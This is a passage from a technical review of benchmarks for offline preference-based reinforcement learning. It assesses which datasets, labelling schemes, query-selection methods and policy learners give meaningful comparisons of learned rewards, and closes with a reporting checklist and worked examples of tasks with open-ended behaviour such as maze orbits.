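When Choi and colleagues gave OPRL the new formula as well, its score on box-close rose from 4.7 to 47.3, close to LiRE's 51.5, although OPRL's results had a reported spread of 39.7 points between runs. Much of LiRE's apparent lead over OPRL on this task may therefore come from the formula, which any method that fits a reward model can adopt.

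How long the reward model is trained matters just as much. The main experiments train it for 300 passes over the labelled pairs. With 5,000 passes, the standard model's score on box-close tripled to 31.8. LiRE with the exponential formula rose from 22.7 to 83.1, overtaking LiRE with the new formula, which reached 76.6. A low score in the main table can mean that the reward model's training stopped too early. The published baselines also contain at least one inconsistency. OPRL's score on lever-pull is 54.7 in the main table but 96.0 in an appendix table that appears to describe the same experiment. Anyone comparing a new method with these baselines should retrain them.

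The ranking of methods can reverse between two datasets for the same task. On the medium-expert data for box-close, DPPO, which learns a policy from labels without a reward model, scored 41.0 and LiRE scored 25.3. On the medium-replay data, DPPO scored 10.2 and LiRE scored 51.5. A result on "Meta-World box-close" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also identifies the dataset.

Choi and colleagues also tried human labels on a new set of recordings for button-press-topdown. A single member of the team gave 200 labels for each method, so the test provides little evidence of how much people's answers vary. With the exponential formula, the standard model reached 38.0 per cent and LiRE reached 78.3 per cent. With the new formula, the standard model reached 43.3 per cent and LiRE reached 90.7 per cent.

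### DeepMind Control

Choi and colleagues built medium-replay datasets for three locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. They stopped collecting when the agent's return was about halfway to its eventual level. The table shows returns with IQL. Both learned rewards use 500 labels and LiRE's formula.

| Task | True reward | Uninformative | Standard | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker-walk | 839.6 | 234.1 | 677.4 | 822.3 |
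| hopper-hop | 158.0 | 19.8 | 54.0 | 99.1 |
| humanoid-walk | 250.9 | 65.1 | 84.4 | 104.1 |

These datasets also pass the screen with IQL. Walker-walk gives the clearest measure of weak and middling reward models, but LiRE already scores near the top of its scale. Hopper-hop and humanoid-walk leave more room for better methods. Their true-reward returns are low relative to the maximum of 1,000 per episode, so the policy learner or the data may also be limiting the results.

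### ExORL's exploration data

The exploration data in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* are much broader and come from the ExORL collection. The agent that collected them received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. For each of four simulated bodies, the researchers used 5 million steps and defined four tasks. For example, they used the same walker recordings for standing, walking, running and flipping.

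Sharing recordings between tasks is a good way to make the reward matter, because a policy that ignores its reward behaves the same way in every task and so cannot walk forwards in one and backwards in another. However, the main comparison does not include IQL trained on the true reward or on a wrong one, and both are necessary to judge the dataset.

On the walker tasks, five existing preference-learning methods, each with 2,000 labelled pairs, scored between 199 and 220 on walking and between 89 and 96 on running. One of them, LiRE, scored 199.1 on walking, although it had scored 822 on the same task with Choi and colleagues' recordings and only 500 labels. The exploration data contain enough to learn from, because the researchers' own method reached 961.5 on walking. One possible explanation for LiRE's low score is that IQL, which it uses, cannot learn to walk from the exploration data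 even with the true reward. In that case, the score would not be evidence about LiRE's reward model.

The quadruped recordings look more promising. The same five methods averaged between 309 and 631 over their four tasks, so the methods at least score differently on this data. OPRL came first and LiRE fourth. OPRL could choose its own pairs to label, so the comparison does not isolate the quality of the reward models.

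One of the maze tasks fails simply because the recordings rarely reach its goal. The ball starts in the top left of four rooms, and the goal is in the bottom right. The researchers' method scored 926.6 for a goal in the top-left room but 6.2 for this one. In a separate comparison, five methods that received true rewards scored no higher than 236.1 on the bottom-right goal. A designer should drop this goal or collect more data near it.

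Preference learning may need better coverage than learning from a known reward. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) proves a limit on how much data its algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy. The proof assumes *bounded trajectory concentrability*, which roughly means that the recordings must represent a good policy's whole trajectories as well as its individual steps. Exploration data can contain every step of a route without containing the whole route. Stitching might still produce a good policy from such data, but this kind of guarantee may not apply.

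### Human labels on Adroit and Meta-World

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* also covers Adroit, the simulated hand that neither D4RL screen included. It compared existing human labels for the pen-turning task with the true reward. The labels contradicted the reward in 60 per cent of pairs on the "pen-human" dataset and 55 per cent on "pen-cloned", which is worse than guessing. Yet on pen-human, DPPO scored 76.3 and the paper's own method 70.2.

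The labellers may have judged something other than the true reward, but such labels seem unlikely to explain most of the success at the task, so much of it probably comes from the recordings. For this task, the researchers also added a behaviour-cloning component to their method. This strengthens the case against using Adroit to test learned rewards, at least until someone trains the same policy learners with every reward set to zero.

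The same paper reused the human-labelled button-press data from Choi and colleagues. In its test, LiRE scored 70.0 per cent and the new method scored 71.2, so the two performed about equally. LiRE had scored 90.7 per cent in the original test, and comparing the new method with that figure would make it look much worse than LiRE.

### Continued use of D4RL

Researchers still test new methods on D4RL locomotion. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses it alongside Meta-World recordings from a 2024 paper by Hejna and colleagues. The method starts with ten labelled pairs, uses a pretrained video model to match clips of unlabelled segments to clips of labelled ones, and then infers labels for thousands of further pairs.

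Results from so few labels need to be compared with those of a policy trained without any. On several D4RL locomotion datasets, a policy does well even when trained with every reward set to zero, so a high score there does not by itself show that the method learned anything from ten labels. The Meta-World results need the same comparison, because Choi and colleagues tested wrong rewards only on their own datasets.

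Anyone considering other collections of offline data, such as OGBench, Robomimic or NeoRL-2, should look for a wrong-reward check on the exact dataset and policy learner they plan to use, and run one if none exists.

### Verdicts

| Dataset | Verdict for testing learned rewards | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, 110 trajectories per task (Li and colleagues) | Unsuitable for most comparisons | Wrong rewards often do as well as behaviour cloning |
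| Meta-World medium-replay (Choi and colleagues): lever-pull, box-close | Suitable with IQL | Gaps of over 90 points between true and uninformative rewards |
| Same source: button-press-topdown, sweep-into | Suitable with IQL for strong methods | A standard reward model does no better than an uninformative reward |
| Same source: dial-turn, sweep | Suitable with IQL as secondary tests | Large gaps, but a standard model already does fairly well |
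| Same source: button-press-topdown-wall | Use with caution | A learned reward beats the true one |
| Same source: drawer-open | Unsuitable at 500 labels or more | A standard model already succeeds 98 per cent of the time |
| Meta-World medium-expert (Choi and colleagues): box-close, sweep, hammer | Suitable with IQL, given many runs | Gaps of over 60 points, but LiRE's results vary widely between runs |
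| DeepMind Control medium-replay (Choi and colleagues) | Suitable with IQL | Uninformative rewards earn less than a third of the true-reward return |
| ExORL: cheetah, walker, quadruped | Promising but unproven | Shared recordings help, but IQL needs runs with true and wrong rewards |
| ExORL: maze goal in the bottom right | Unsuitable | Too few recordings near the goal |
| Adroit pen with human labels | Probably unsuitable | Policies do well although most labels contradict the true reward |
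| Meta-World recordings from Hejna and colleagues | Not assessed | Needs its own wrong-reward check |
| OGBench, Robomimic, NeoRL-2 | Not assessed | Each dataset needs a check with the chosen policy learner |

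## Running a comparison: labels, policy learners and measures

Which of two reward-learning methods performs better can depend on who labels the pairs, which algorithm trains the policy and how the researcher averages the runs, even on a dataset that passes the screen. In the smallest maze, Shin and colleagues found that one way of choosing pairs beat random choice by 15 points when AWR trained the policy but lost by 32 points when CQL did.

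### Labels from a program

The cheapest labels are *scripted labels*, which a program works out from the true reward. Shin and colleagues used them in their main comparison. They cost nothing, so a researcher can repeat the experiment many times, and every pair has a known right answer. But people are less consistent than this program. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore wrote a labelling program that imitates some human failings. Their benchmark tests online learning, but the same program can label recorded segments. It treats each pair as follows:

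1. If neither segment's total reaches a *skip threshold*, it discards the pair, as a person might when neither clip shows anything useful.
2. If the totals differ by less than an *equality threshold*, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise it draws a preference from the Bradley-Terry model, after multiplying both totals by a constant β. With β = 0 it tosses a coin, and with a very large β it always picks the higher total.
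4. With probability ε, it reverses the answer.

Another setting makes the program give more weight to later steps by multiplying the reward at step t of an H-step segment by γ^(H−t). With γ = 0.9, the value Lee and colleagues used, the last ten steps of a 100-step segment carry about 65 per cent of the weight.

Lee and colleagues compare a perfect labeller with five others that each have one failing, so the comparison shows which failing causes a drop in performance. One labeller has β = 1, one gives the wrong answer one time in ten (ε = 0.1), one skips pairs, one declares ties and one is short-sighted.

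The effect of these settings depends on the scale of the rewards. With β = 1, the program picks the better segment 99 per cent of the time when the totals differ by 5, but only 51 per cent of the time when they differ by 0.05. Multiplying every reward by 100 would turn the second case into the first. The two thresholds depend on scale in the same way. A sensible approach is to look at the differences in total reward within randomly drawn pairs from the dataset, choose a threshold that makes, say, one pair in ten a tie, and publish both the threshold and the share of ties.

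Ties and skipped pairs did little harm in Lee and colleagues' experiments. When they trained a four-legged robot to walk, labellers that used these options led to better results than the perfect labeller. Wrong answers did more harm. Both algorithms often did badly with the labeller that had β = 1 and with the one that made mistakes, and label smoothing, a common remedy for noisy labels, did not help. A comparison that uses only perfect labels therefore leaves out wrong answers, the most harmful of these failings.

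### Labels from people

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) labelled the data for *Preference Transformer* themselves. They watched pairs of recorded three-second clips and could choose a neutral answer. They collected between 100 and 1,000 labels per dataset and reported that this took ten minutes or less for most datasets. That looks too short for the sets of 500 labels, because it allows at most 1.2 seconds per pair of clips.

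Their instructions covered things that the true reward expresses poorly. On Hopper, labellers had to mark down an unsteady landing even if the robot had travelled further. In one AntMaze pair, the program ranked the robot closer to the goal higher, even though it had flipped over, while the person preferred the other robot. Kim and colleagues found that people and the program disagreed often on every task, and warned that scripted labels can give misleading results.

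The comparison covered three reward models, with IQL as the policy learner and eight runs for each. The standard model scores each step separately. The second is a recurrent network, which remembers earlier steps. The Preference Transformer also uses earlier steps, and it learns a weight for each step, so a fall can count for more than a stretch of ordinary walking. The table shows average scores for the three groups of tasks.

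| Reward model | Locomotion, scripted | Locomotion, human | AntMaze, scripted | AntMaze, human | Robot arm, scripted | Robot arm, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.6 | 62.4 | 26.3 | 20.2 | 77.3 | 72.8 |
| Recurrent | 85.6 | 71.0 | 39.0 | 24.3 | 73.4 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 80.1 | 83.7 | 50.0 | 49.4 | 77.6 | 74.7 |

The recurrent model is the best of the three on locomotion with scripted labels but is 13 points behind the Preference Transformer with human labels, so a researcher who used only scripted labels would have chosen a different model than one who used human labels.

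The locomotion averages need careful reading, though, because the standard model's drop comes almost entirely from Hopper. On hopper-medium-replay its score fell from 62.8 to 11.6, and the human-label runs had a standard deviation of 30 points. On walker2d-medium-expert, all three models scored between 108 and 111 with either kind of label. That dataset belongs to a group that fails the screen, and it adds about the same amount to every average, so it doesn't help distinguish the models or the label types.

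For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected labels on a much larger scale, paying about 100 people with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. Each worker received a task description and five examples that experts had labelled and explained. The researchers also mixed in pairs with known expert labels and discarded work that fell below an accuracy threshold. In a trial on a simulated left turn at a junction, these measures raised the workers' agreement with the experts to 98 per cent. This figure does not measure how often the workers agreed with the true reward.

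On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, Yuan and colleagues found that the effect of the labeller varied with the policy learner and the reward model. With IQL and a standard reward model, the average was 73.7 for scripted labels and 73.3 for crowd labels. With TD3BC, a policy learner that adds behaviour cloning to an online algorithm, the average fell from 74.8 to 51.9 when crowd labels replaced scripted ones. With TD3BC and a transformer-based reward model, it rose from 63.3 to 71.8.

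The two studies got opposite results on hopper-medium-replay, although both used IQL and human labels. Kim and colleagues' transformer scored 84.5 and their standard model 11.6, while Yuan and colleagues' version of the same transformer scored 22.7 and their standard model 87.1. The labellers, code and number of runs differed, and Yuan and colleagues ran each condition only three times. Neither result is good evidence about which model suits human labels.

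Human labels for Adroit's pen-turning task contradicted the true reward in more than half of the pairs, according to the 2026 reanalysis. How often people disagree with the program evidently depends on the task and the instructions. Researchers can measure this with little effort by running the program on the pairs that people have labelled, and they should publish the result for each dataset.

A sound plan is to rank methods using scripted labels, including some deliberate mistakes, and then check the ranking using human labels. If people were asked to judge by something other than the true reward, a lower score on that reward may only mean that the policy did what they wanted. The comparison then needs another measure, which a later section covers.

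### Six participants in the medium maze

In a small study by Shin and colleagues, six people taught the ball to reach a goal in maze2d-medium and to orbit an open maze. The reward models took too long to retrain between questions, so each person first labelled 100 randomly drawn pairs. Each method then picked 15 labels from this pool.

With the labels of all six people pooled, choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement led to a score of 122.6, compared with 134.6 for a policy trained on the true reward and 44.8 for one that acted at random. Fifteen labels from untrained people therefore recovered about 87 per cent of the improvement over random achieved with the true reward. This is strong evidence that people can supply usable labels for this dataset, which passes the screen with the same policy learner, AWR.

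The study does not show that choosing pairs actively works better than choosing them at random. Shin and colleagues describe ensemble disagreement as the best method, but picking 15 labels at random from the same pool scored 122.5. With each person's labels used separately, random choice averaged 119.8 and disagreement 117.3. Random choice did better for four of the six people, and for a fifth the scores differed by 0.01. The other three active methods did worse than random choice, both on average across the six people and with the pooled labels.

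Shin and colleagues attribute this to the size of the pool, since a method can't select the most informative pair if nobody has labelled it. That is plausible, and disagreement did catch up when the pool grew from 100 to 600 labels. But a lead of 0.1 points is too small to support the explanation.

### Choosing which pairs to label

*Ensemble disagreement* requires several reward models that differ only in their random starting values. OPRL uses seven. Each model predicts which segment the labeller will prefer. If a fraction p of the models predict A, the pair's disagreement is

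p(1 − p).

If all seven models predict A, the value is 0, and a label would probably improve them little. A split of six to one gives 6/7 × 1/7 ≈ 0.12, five to two gives 0.20, and four to three gives 0.24. The algorithm selects the pair with the highest value for labelling, retrains the models on the new label and searches again. Seven models can produce only these four values, so many pairs will tie for the highest, and the researcher needs a rule for choosing among them.

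This measure counts votes regardless of how confident the models are. Suppose that, for one pair, four models give A a probability of 0.95 and three give it 0.05. For another pair, four give A 0.55 and three give it 0.45. Disagreement is 0.24 in both cases, but the second pair may be a tie.

*Information gain* separates the two. Let H be the entropy of a prediction, which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. Then

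information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

The first pair's average prediction is 0.56, which has an entropy of 0.99 bits, while each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.70 bits. For the second pair, the average and the separate predictions are all close to 0.5, so the gain is only 0.007 bits.

*Dropout* can be used instead of training seven networks, and it takes less time. It uses one network and switches off random parts of its last layer at each pass. Shin and colleagues made 30 passes per segment and treated the results as if they came from 30 models. They tested disagreement and information gain with both ensembles and dropout, which gives four active methods to compare with random choice.

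Because the segments in an offline dataset already exist, the algorithm can score many candidate pairs in parallel and stop searching whenever time runs out.

Other studies give some support for choosing pairs actively. In Lee and colleagues' four-legged walking task, choosing pairs by uncertainty beat uniform random choice over ten runs, even though more of the chosen pairs were ties. Choosing pairs to cover a wide range of behaviour brought no improvement. With 100 new crowd labels on hopper-medium-replay, Yuan and colleagues scored 42.8 when they chose pairs at random, 63.3 when they chose by ensemble disagreement and 44.5 when they chose by the entropy of the prediction.

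Yuan and colleagues report a similar advantage on an AntMaze dataset, but those figures are doubtful. Two of the three scores, 46.95 and 62.69, also appear in the paper's main table as results of other experiments on the same dataset, one of which used CQL instead of IQL. The main table also gives IQL and TD3BC identical true-reward scores on all three Walker2d datasets. These look like copying errors, so anyone using the results as baselines should rerun the experiments.

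### OPRL's comparison of five methods

Shin and colleagues compared the five ways of choosing pairs on the datasets they kept after screening. They used scripted labels, trained the policies with AWR and averaged three runs. In the table, as before, a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

| Method | maze2d-umaze | maze2d-medium | halfcheetah-random | flow-merge-random | kitchen-complete |
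|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 78.2 | 71.6 | 96.1 | 110.1 | 79.6 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 93.5 | 86.4 | 113.7 | 89.0 | 105.0 |
| Ensemble information gain | 89.2 | 71.0 | 100.6 | 92.1 | 158.8 |
| Dropout disagreement | 88.0 | 52.6 | 84.4 | 86.2 | 48.5 |
| Dropout information gain | 61.3 | 44.4 | 91.7 | 84.2 | 65.4 |

Shin and colleagues conclude that ensemble disagreement was best on three of the five tasks and beat random choice on all five. The first claim matches the table, but the second does not. On flow-merge-random, random choice scored 110.1 and disagreement 89.0. Random choice beat all four active methods there, as Shin and colleagues note when discussing that task.

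These gaps are hard to interpret without converting them back into returns. On flow-merge-random, the 21-point deficit is about 9 units of return. That is much less than the unexplained 31-unit gap between behaviour cloning and the random policy in the screen, so it may be noise. The 17.6-point lead on halfcheetah-random is 52 units of return, or 0.4 points on D4RL's scale. No convincing screen supports the use of kitchen-complete. The evidence for ensemble disagreement therefore comes mainly from the two mazes.

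The number of labels is also unclear. The caption for these results lists five initial pairs and five rounds of one query on maze2d-umaze, which makes ten labels, but the text describes ten rounds, which makes 15. A later study would need the exact number to make a fair comparison.

### Changing the policy learner or the average

The advantage in the smallest maze disappears when CQL replaces AWR, with ensemble disagreement scoring 54.8 and random choice 87.0. The next table shows how the results for maze2d-medium depend on the policy learner and the kind of average. It also shows how often each reward model picked the right segment in held-out pairs.

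| Method, maze2d-medium | Correct predictions, per cent | AWR, mean | AWR, interquartile mean | CQL, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 68.6 | 71.6 | 90.6 | 41.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 78.3 | 86.4 | 91.4 | 33.1 |
| Ensemble information gain | 82.4 | 71.0 | 86.5 | 115.4 |
| Dropout disagreement | 79.5 | 52.6 | 77.7 | 1.6 |
| Dropout information gain | 75.6 | 44.4 | 36.7 | 34.5 |

With CQL, ensemble information gain performs best by a wide margin, and dropout disagreement barely outperforms a random policy. Shin and colleagues suggest that dropout suits CQL better than ensembles do, but the results on the medium maze do not support this. They also suggest that how well a method of choosing pairs works depends on the policy learner. If so, any claim about the best method should always specify the learner.

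The *interquartile mean* reduces the influence of extreme runs by discarding the top and bottom quarters of the results. With three runs, this amounts to

(0.25 × worst + middle + 0.25 × best) / 1.5.

By this measure, the lead of ensemble disagreement over random choice shrinks from 14.8 points to 0.8 in the medium maze and from 15.3 to 6.7 in the smallest maze.

If both averages describe the same three runs, the middle run equals twice the interquartile mean minus the ordinary mean. For the medium maze this gives 109.6 for random choice and 96.4 for disagreement, which reverses their order. The worst run with random choice must also have scored −4 or lower, below a policy that acts at random. That one failed run would explain most of disagreement's lead. Avoiding such failures could be a real benefit of active choice, but three runs are too few to show how often they happen. The calculation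 is also uncertain, because the published averages for kitchen-complete imply negative scores on a task where the lowest possible score is zero.

Most published comparisons need more runs. Kim and colleagues found a standard deviation of 15.8 points when they trained IQL on hopper-medium-replay with the true reward. If two methods vary that much, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 13 points with three runs each, and about 7 with ten. A 15-point lead with three runs each is barely larger than its standard error. Lee and colleagues set a better example by running each experiment ten times and publishing 95 per cent confidence intervals.

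New random seeds do not capture every source of variation. Kim and colleagues trained all eight runs on one set of labels per dataset, so the spread of their results does not include variation from the choice of pairs to label. A comparison of ways to choose pairs should draw new pairs for each run. Giving every method the same initial pairs within a run removes some of the noise from the measured difference between methods.

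If a dataset fails the screen, more runs will not make its results informative. On halfcheetah-medium, all five methods scored between 94 and 103. On the same scale, training with a constant reward scores 97 and training with a reward of zeros scores 95, so the ranking there is not useful for comparing reward models. The same problem can affect tests of seemingly minor technical choices, such as ensemble size. Shin and colleagues tested ensembles of 3, 7 and 14 models on hopper-medium, where returns with disagreement ranged from 1,024.5 to 1,116.1. AWR with a constant reward had already reached 1,192.8 on that dataset.

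### Label accuracy and policy performance

A reward model that predicts new labels more accurately need not lead to a better policy. Comparing reward models by label accuracy alone takes much less computation than training policies and avoids the noise that the policy learner adds, but it can rank methods differently. In the medium maze, the reward model from ensemble information gain predicted 82.4 per cent of labels correctly, and its policy scored 71.0 with AWR. With ensemble disagreement, the figures were 78.3 per cent and 86.4. Random choice had the least accurate reward model but the second-highest mean score.

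Part of this mismatch may be noise from three runs, but some is also to be expected, because accuracy weights every test pair equally while a policy depends heavily on the rewards at a few positions. A reward model could rank all distant positions correctly but peak one step to the left of the goal. Few test pairs compare those two spots, so its accuracy would be high, but the ball would stop in the wrong place. Another model might confuse two distant corners that a good policy never visits, which would lower its accuracy without reducing the return.

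Accuracy also depends only on which total is higher. A policy learner uses the size of the differences too, because it may have to weigh a small gain now against a larger one later. Two reward models with identical accuracy can therefore produce different policies.

Both measures are worth publishing because together they help locate a failure. Low accuracy suggests a problem with the labels or the reward model. High accuracy with a low return, as with dropout disagreement under CQL, suggests a problem with the policy learner or reward errors in cases that the test pairs rarely cover. Training the same learner on the true reward helps distinguish between these two causes.

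### Scores above the true reward's

Policies trained on a learned reward often score higher than policies trained on the reward that defines the score, although in principle they should not. How to interpret such a result depends on why it happened.

The scale sometimes exaggerates small differences. Ensemble disagreement scored 113.7 on halfcheetah-random, but the 13.7 points above 100 equal 0.3 points on D4RL's scale, and the robot hardly moves at either score.

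The policy learner has sometimes failed with the true reward. Yuan and colleagues trained CQL on recordings of an expert turning a pen with Adroit's simulated hand. It scored −1.4 with the true reward and between 119 and 139 with learned rewards. They found the same pattern on expert recordings of opening a door and hammering a nail. As a result, CQL's average over all nine Adroit datasets was 2.1 with the true reward and more than 40 with each kind of learned reward. Copying an expert may be enough for these tasks, so the results don't show that preferences carry more information than the true reward. A run with every reward set to zero would test whether copying is enough.

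Bounding or rescaling the learned reward can also make training easier. Yuan and colleagues limit their standard model's scores to between −1 and 1, and Kim and colleagues rescale learned rewards by the range of returns in the dataset. A fair comparison applies the same steps to the true reward. If the learned reward still produces a better policy, it may be giving the policy learner more useful guidance during the task. Shin and colleagues explain their kitchen results this way, and something similar could explain why LiRE outperforms the true reward on one button-press task.

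Finally, people may know something that the designer left out of the reward. Yuan and colleagues wrote a driving reward with eight parts, including penalties for collisions and lane changes. In the left-turn task, IQL succeeded in 53 per cent of episodes with this reward and 70 per cent with one learned from crowd labels. In one recorded case, the policy trained on the written reward hit the car in front, while the other policy stopped and waited. But on a straight road the written reward did better, with 71 per cent success against 62. Success rate is a fairer measure here than the written reward, because neither policy was trained on success directly.

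### A reporting checklist

A published comparison should let readers check the following points:

- **Dataset.** Give the exact name and version. Publish all the returns from the screening procedure, with the same policy learner as in the comparison.
- **Scripted labels.** State β, the error rate and both thresholds in units of the reward, and the share of pairs that were ties.
- **Human labels.** Describe the labellers, their instructions and any filtering. Report how often they disagreed with the true reward on the same pairs.
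- **Queries.** Count all labels, including the initial ones. Give the segment length, the size of the pool and the rule for choosing pairs, and always include random choice as a baseline.
- **Policy learner.** List its settings and explain how they were tuned. Repeat the main comparison with a second learner that also passes the screen.
- **Runs.** Aim for at least ten per condition, with new labels in each. Publish every score, so that readers can calculate any average they prefer.
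- **Scale.** Define 0 and 100, and print the raw returns beside the normalised scores.
- **Reward model.** Report its accuracy on pairs kept out of training next to the final policy's return.
- **Scores above 100.** Rescale the true reward in the same way as the learned one, train the policy again and report the result.

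## Building tasks with open-ended behaviour

Researchers can often build a new task from old recordings. They choose a behaviour that the people who collected the data never had in mind, check that the recordings contain its parts, and ask someone to label segments by how well they match the behaviour. Shin and colleagues did this with recordings from two mazes and from CartPole.

| Wanted behaviour | Recordings | Labeller | Labels | Reported result |
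|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal without entering a marked region | maze2d-medium: trips to random goals | Not named | 25 active queries | The ball takes a longer route around the region |
| Orbit counter-clockwise | Open maze: trips between random points | One of the researchers; later, six participants | Not stated | The ball keeps circling the maze |
| Orbit clockwise, trace a digital 2, trace a Z, stay at the top | The same open-maze recordings | Not named | Not stated | Pictures of the learned paths, except for the clockwise orbit |
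| Balance the pole, spin it clockwise, spin it counter-clockwise | CartPole: 1,000 random trajectories of 200 steps | Not named | Not stated | Each behaviour occurs more often than in the recordings |

*OPAL* (Shin and Brown, 2021), an early workshop version, taught only the counter-clockwise orbit in the open maze, and the 2023 paper added the other four behaviours there. Because label counts are missing, later researchers can't tell whether a new method needs fewer labels than OPRL did on these tasks. The figure of 25 may also be incomplete. If Shin and colleagues also started with five random pairs, as in their main maze experiments, the total was 30.

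### A detour to a goal

In the constrained version of maze2d-medium, no wall surrounds the marked region, so the ball can cross it, but the person giving the labels prefers that it doesn't.

A *goal detector*, a function that returns 1 when the ball is at the goal and 0 everywhere else, cannot express this preference. Shin and colleagues note that earlier offline RL work used such a detector as the reward. Suppose the short route crosses the region and takes 100 steps, while the detour takes 150. With γ = 0.99 and a single reward of 1 on arrival, the short route has a discounted return of 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 and the detour 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22. The short route therefore scores higher, and more training only makes the ball follow it more reliably.

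Adding a penalty for each step inside the region can make the detour better than the short route. Suppose the short route enters the region at step 40 and spends 20 steps there. After discounting, those 20 steps count as about 12.2, so the detour is better if the penalty is above (0.37 − 0.22) / 12.2 ≈ 0.012 per step. If the goal instead gives a reward of 1 at every step for as long as the ball stays there, the short route's advantage is 100 times larger and the penalty must exceed about 1.2.

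A preference label records which of two segments is better but not by how much, and the policy depends on both. If every labelled pair compares a segment inside the region with an idle one outside it, the reward model may learn that the region is bad without learning that it is bad enough to justify a detour. Some labelled pairs should compare a segment that makes progress towards the goal by crossing the region with one that stays outside it but makes less progress.

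Two detectors, one for the goal and one for the region, would be enough of a reward for the constrained maze if someone chose their weights well. The maze therefore shows that a goal detector alone is too simple, but not that the person's preference is hard to write down. Its main strength as a benchmark is that the ordinary version of the task uses the same recordings, so a researcher can train one policy on labels that ignore the region and another on labels that penalise it. If both policies take the detour, the labels about the region did not cause it.

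### Why an orbit needs velocity

An orbit has no final state for a goal detector to recognise. If the detector marks one point on the circuit as the goal, the ball can go there and stay. Marking the whole circuit doesn't help, since the ball then gets as much reward for staying still anywhere on it as for moving around it.

The same problem affects any reward that depends only on position. A recorded counter-clockwise lap and the same lap in reverse pass through the same positions, so a position-only reward gives them the same total. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts a probability of 0.5 that the labeller prefers the counter-clockwise lap. Changing the reward at any position changes both totals equally, so the prediction stays at 0.5 however many labels the labeller gives.

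Adding velocity solves this. Put the centre of the maze at (0, 0), let the ball be at (x, y) with velocity (vₓ, vᵧ), and set

reward = x·vᵧ − y·vₓ.

At the right-hand side of the maze, at (1, 0), a ball moving up at speed 1 earns 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1, and a ball moving down earns −1. At the top, at (0, 1), a ball moving left earns 0 × 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1, and a ball moving right earns −1. The reward is therefore positive for the desired counter-clockwise motion, negative for clockwise motion, and zero for a ball at rest.

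With OPRL, nobody has to write this formula, because the reward network receives all four numbers of the state and can learn a similar function from the labels. Shin and colleagues plotted the positions and velocities with the highest learned reward and report that they match the labeller's preference. The labeller must also be able to see which way the ball is travelling. A still picture of its path doesn't show this unless the start or end is marked. Labels made from unmarked pictures would be no better than random for this task, even if the network received the velocity.

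Of the other open-maze behaviours, staying at the top depends only on position, so a reward that just detects the top of the maze could express it. This makes it the weakest of the five as a test of learning a detailed reward. The digital 2 needs a reward that uses velocity, because the agent must follow each stroke in a set direction: right along the top, down, left through the middle, down again, and right along the bottom. The strokes don't overlap, so no position requires two different directions. The same is true of the Z.

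However, position and velocity do not record what the ball has already done. Suppose it starts on the bottom stroke of the 2. A reward based on the current state cannot depend on whether the ball has traced the top stroke, so the ball may finish the bottom stroke without tracing the top. An instruction such as "orbit twice, then stop" fails completely for the same reason. The ball passes a given point with the same velocity on its second lap as on its third, when it should have stopped. To get such a behaviour, the designer has to add the missing information, such as a lap count, to the state or use a reward model that takes earlier steps into account. The second remedy also requires giving the policy memory, because a policy that sees only the current state cannot count laps.

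### Stitching separate trips into an orbit

In the orbit recordings, the ball travels between random points on a grid five points wide and three points high. No segment shows a full circuit, but the learned policy can circle the maze indefinitely by stitching together parts of different trips.

The orbit has four sides. In one part of the data, the ball travels right along the bottom and then turns back. In another, it reaches the bottom right corner from elsewhere and travels up the right-hand side. Other trips run left along the top and down the left-hand side. A policy that depends only on the current state isn't tied to the trip it started with, so it can follow the first trip to the corner, the second up the side, and so on around the orbit.

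AWR can do this even though it weights each action by what followed in the same recording. Suppose half the recordings that reach the bottom right corner go up the side and half turn back. With a reward of +1 for each counter-clockwise step and −1 for each clockwise one, the next 20 steps total +20 for going up and −20 for turning back, so AWR copies the upward turn. At the next corner it chooses again from the recordings that passed there. The orbit suits this method because the reward arrives at every step, so the rewards soon after a turn are enough to judge whether it was good.

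Stitching is harder when the reward comes late. Suppose one recording in the constrained maze covers the first half of the detour and then wanders away, while a second covers the other half and reaches the goal, which is worth 10. The return that followed the first half is 0, so AWR as described earlier gives no extra weight to copying it. A learner such as CQL estimates the value of the point where the two recordings meet, so it can pass the 10 back from the second recording to the first, reduced only by discounting. A benchmark built on late rewards can therefore favour one policy learner over another, even if both use the same reward model.

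For stitching to work, the recordings must contain every part of the behaviour in the right direction. Even many trips to the right along the top do not help a ball that has to travel left there. The parts must also meet in similar states, with similar velocities as well as positions. If every trip along the bottom reaches the corner at high speed, and every trip up the side starts there from rest, no recording shows how to make the turn. The policy then has to extrapolate, and the ball may hit the wall.

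A designer can check both conditions before asking anyone for labels. Twelve of the grid's 15 points lie on its edge, so a counter-clockwise lap is 12 short moves between neighbours. The designer can count the recorded steps that match each move, and the recorded turns at each corner, to find where the data are sparse. With random starts and goals, a trip from one point to another should be about as common as the trip back, so the same data can support clockwise and counter-clockwise orbits equally well.

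Shin and colleagues compare their maze data to a mixture of experts because it records competent travel between many starts and goals. The policy therefore has to combine skilful movements but does not have to learn to steer. The open-maze results are good evidence that preferences can redirect existing skills, but they provide little evidence about learning those skills from poor recordings, which is closer to what CartPole tests.

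### CartPole without early endings

For CartPole, Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 trajectories of 200 steps each from a random controller. They used the same recordings to teach three behaviours. In the first, the labeller prefers the pole upright and the cart near the middle of the track. In the other two, called windmills, the labeller prefers the pole to spin as fast as possible, clockwise in one and counter-clockwise in the other.

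Shin and colleagues removed the rules that normally end a CartPole episode early, so the pole could swing freely and the cart could move out of view. Otherwise, the recordings would stop before the pole completed a turn and would contain no windmills to learn from.

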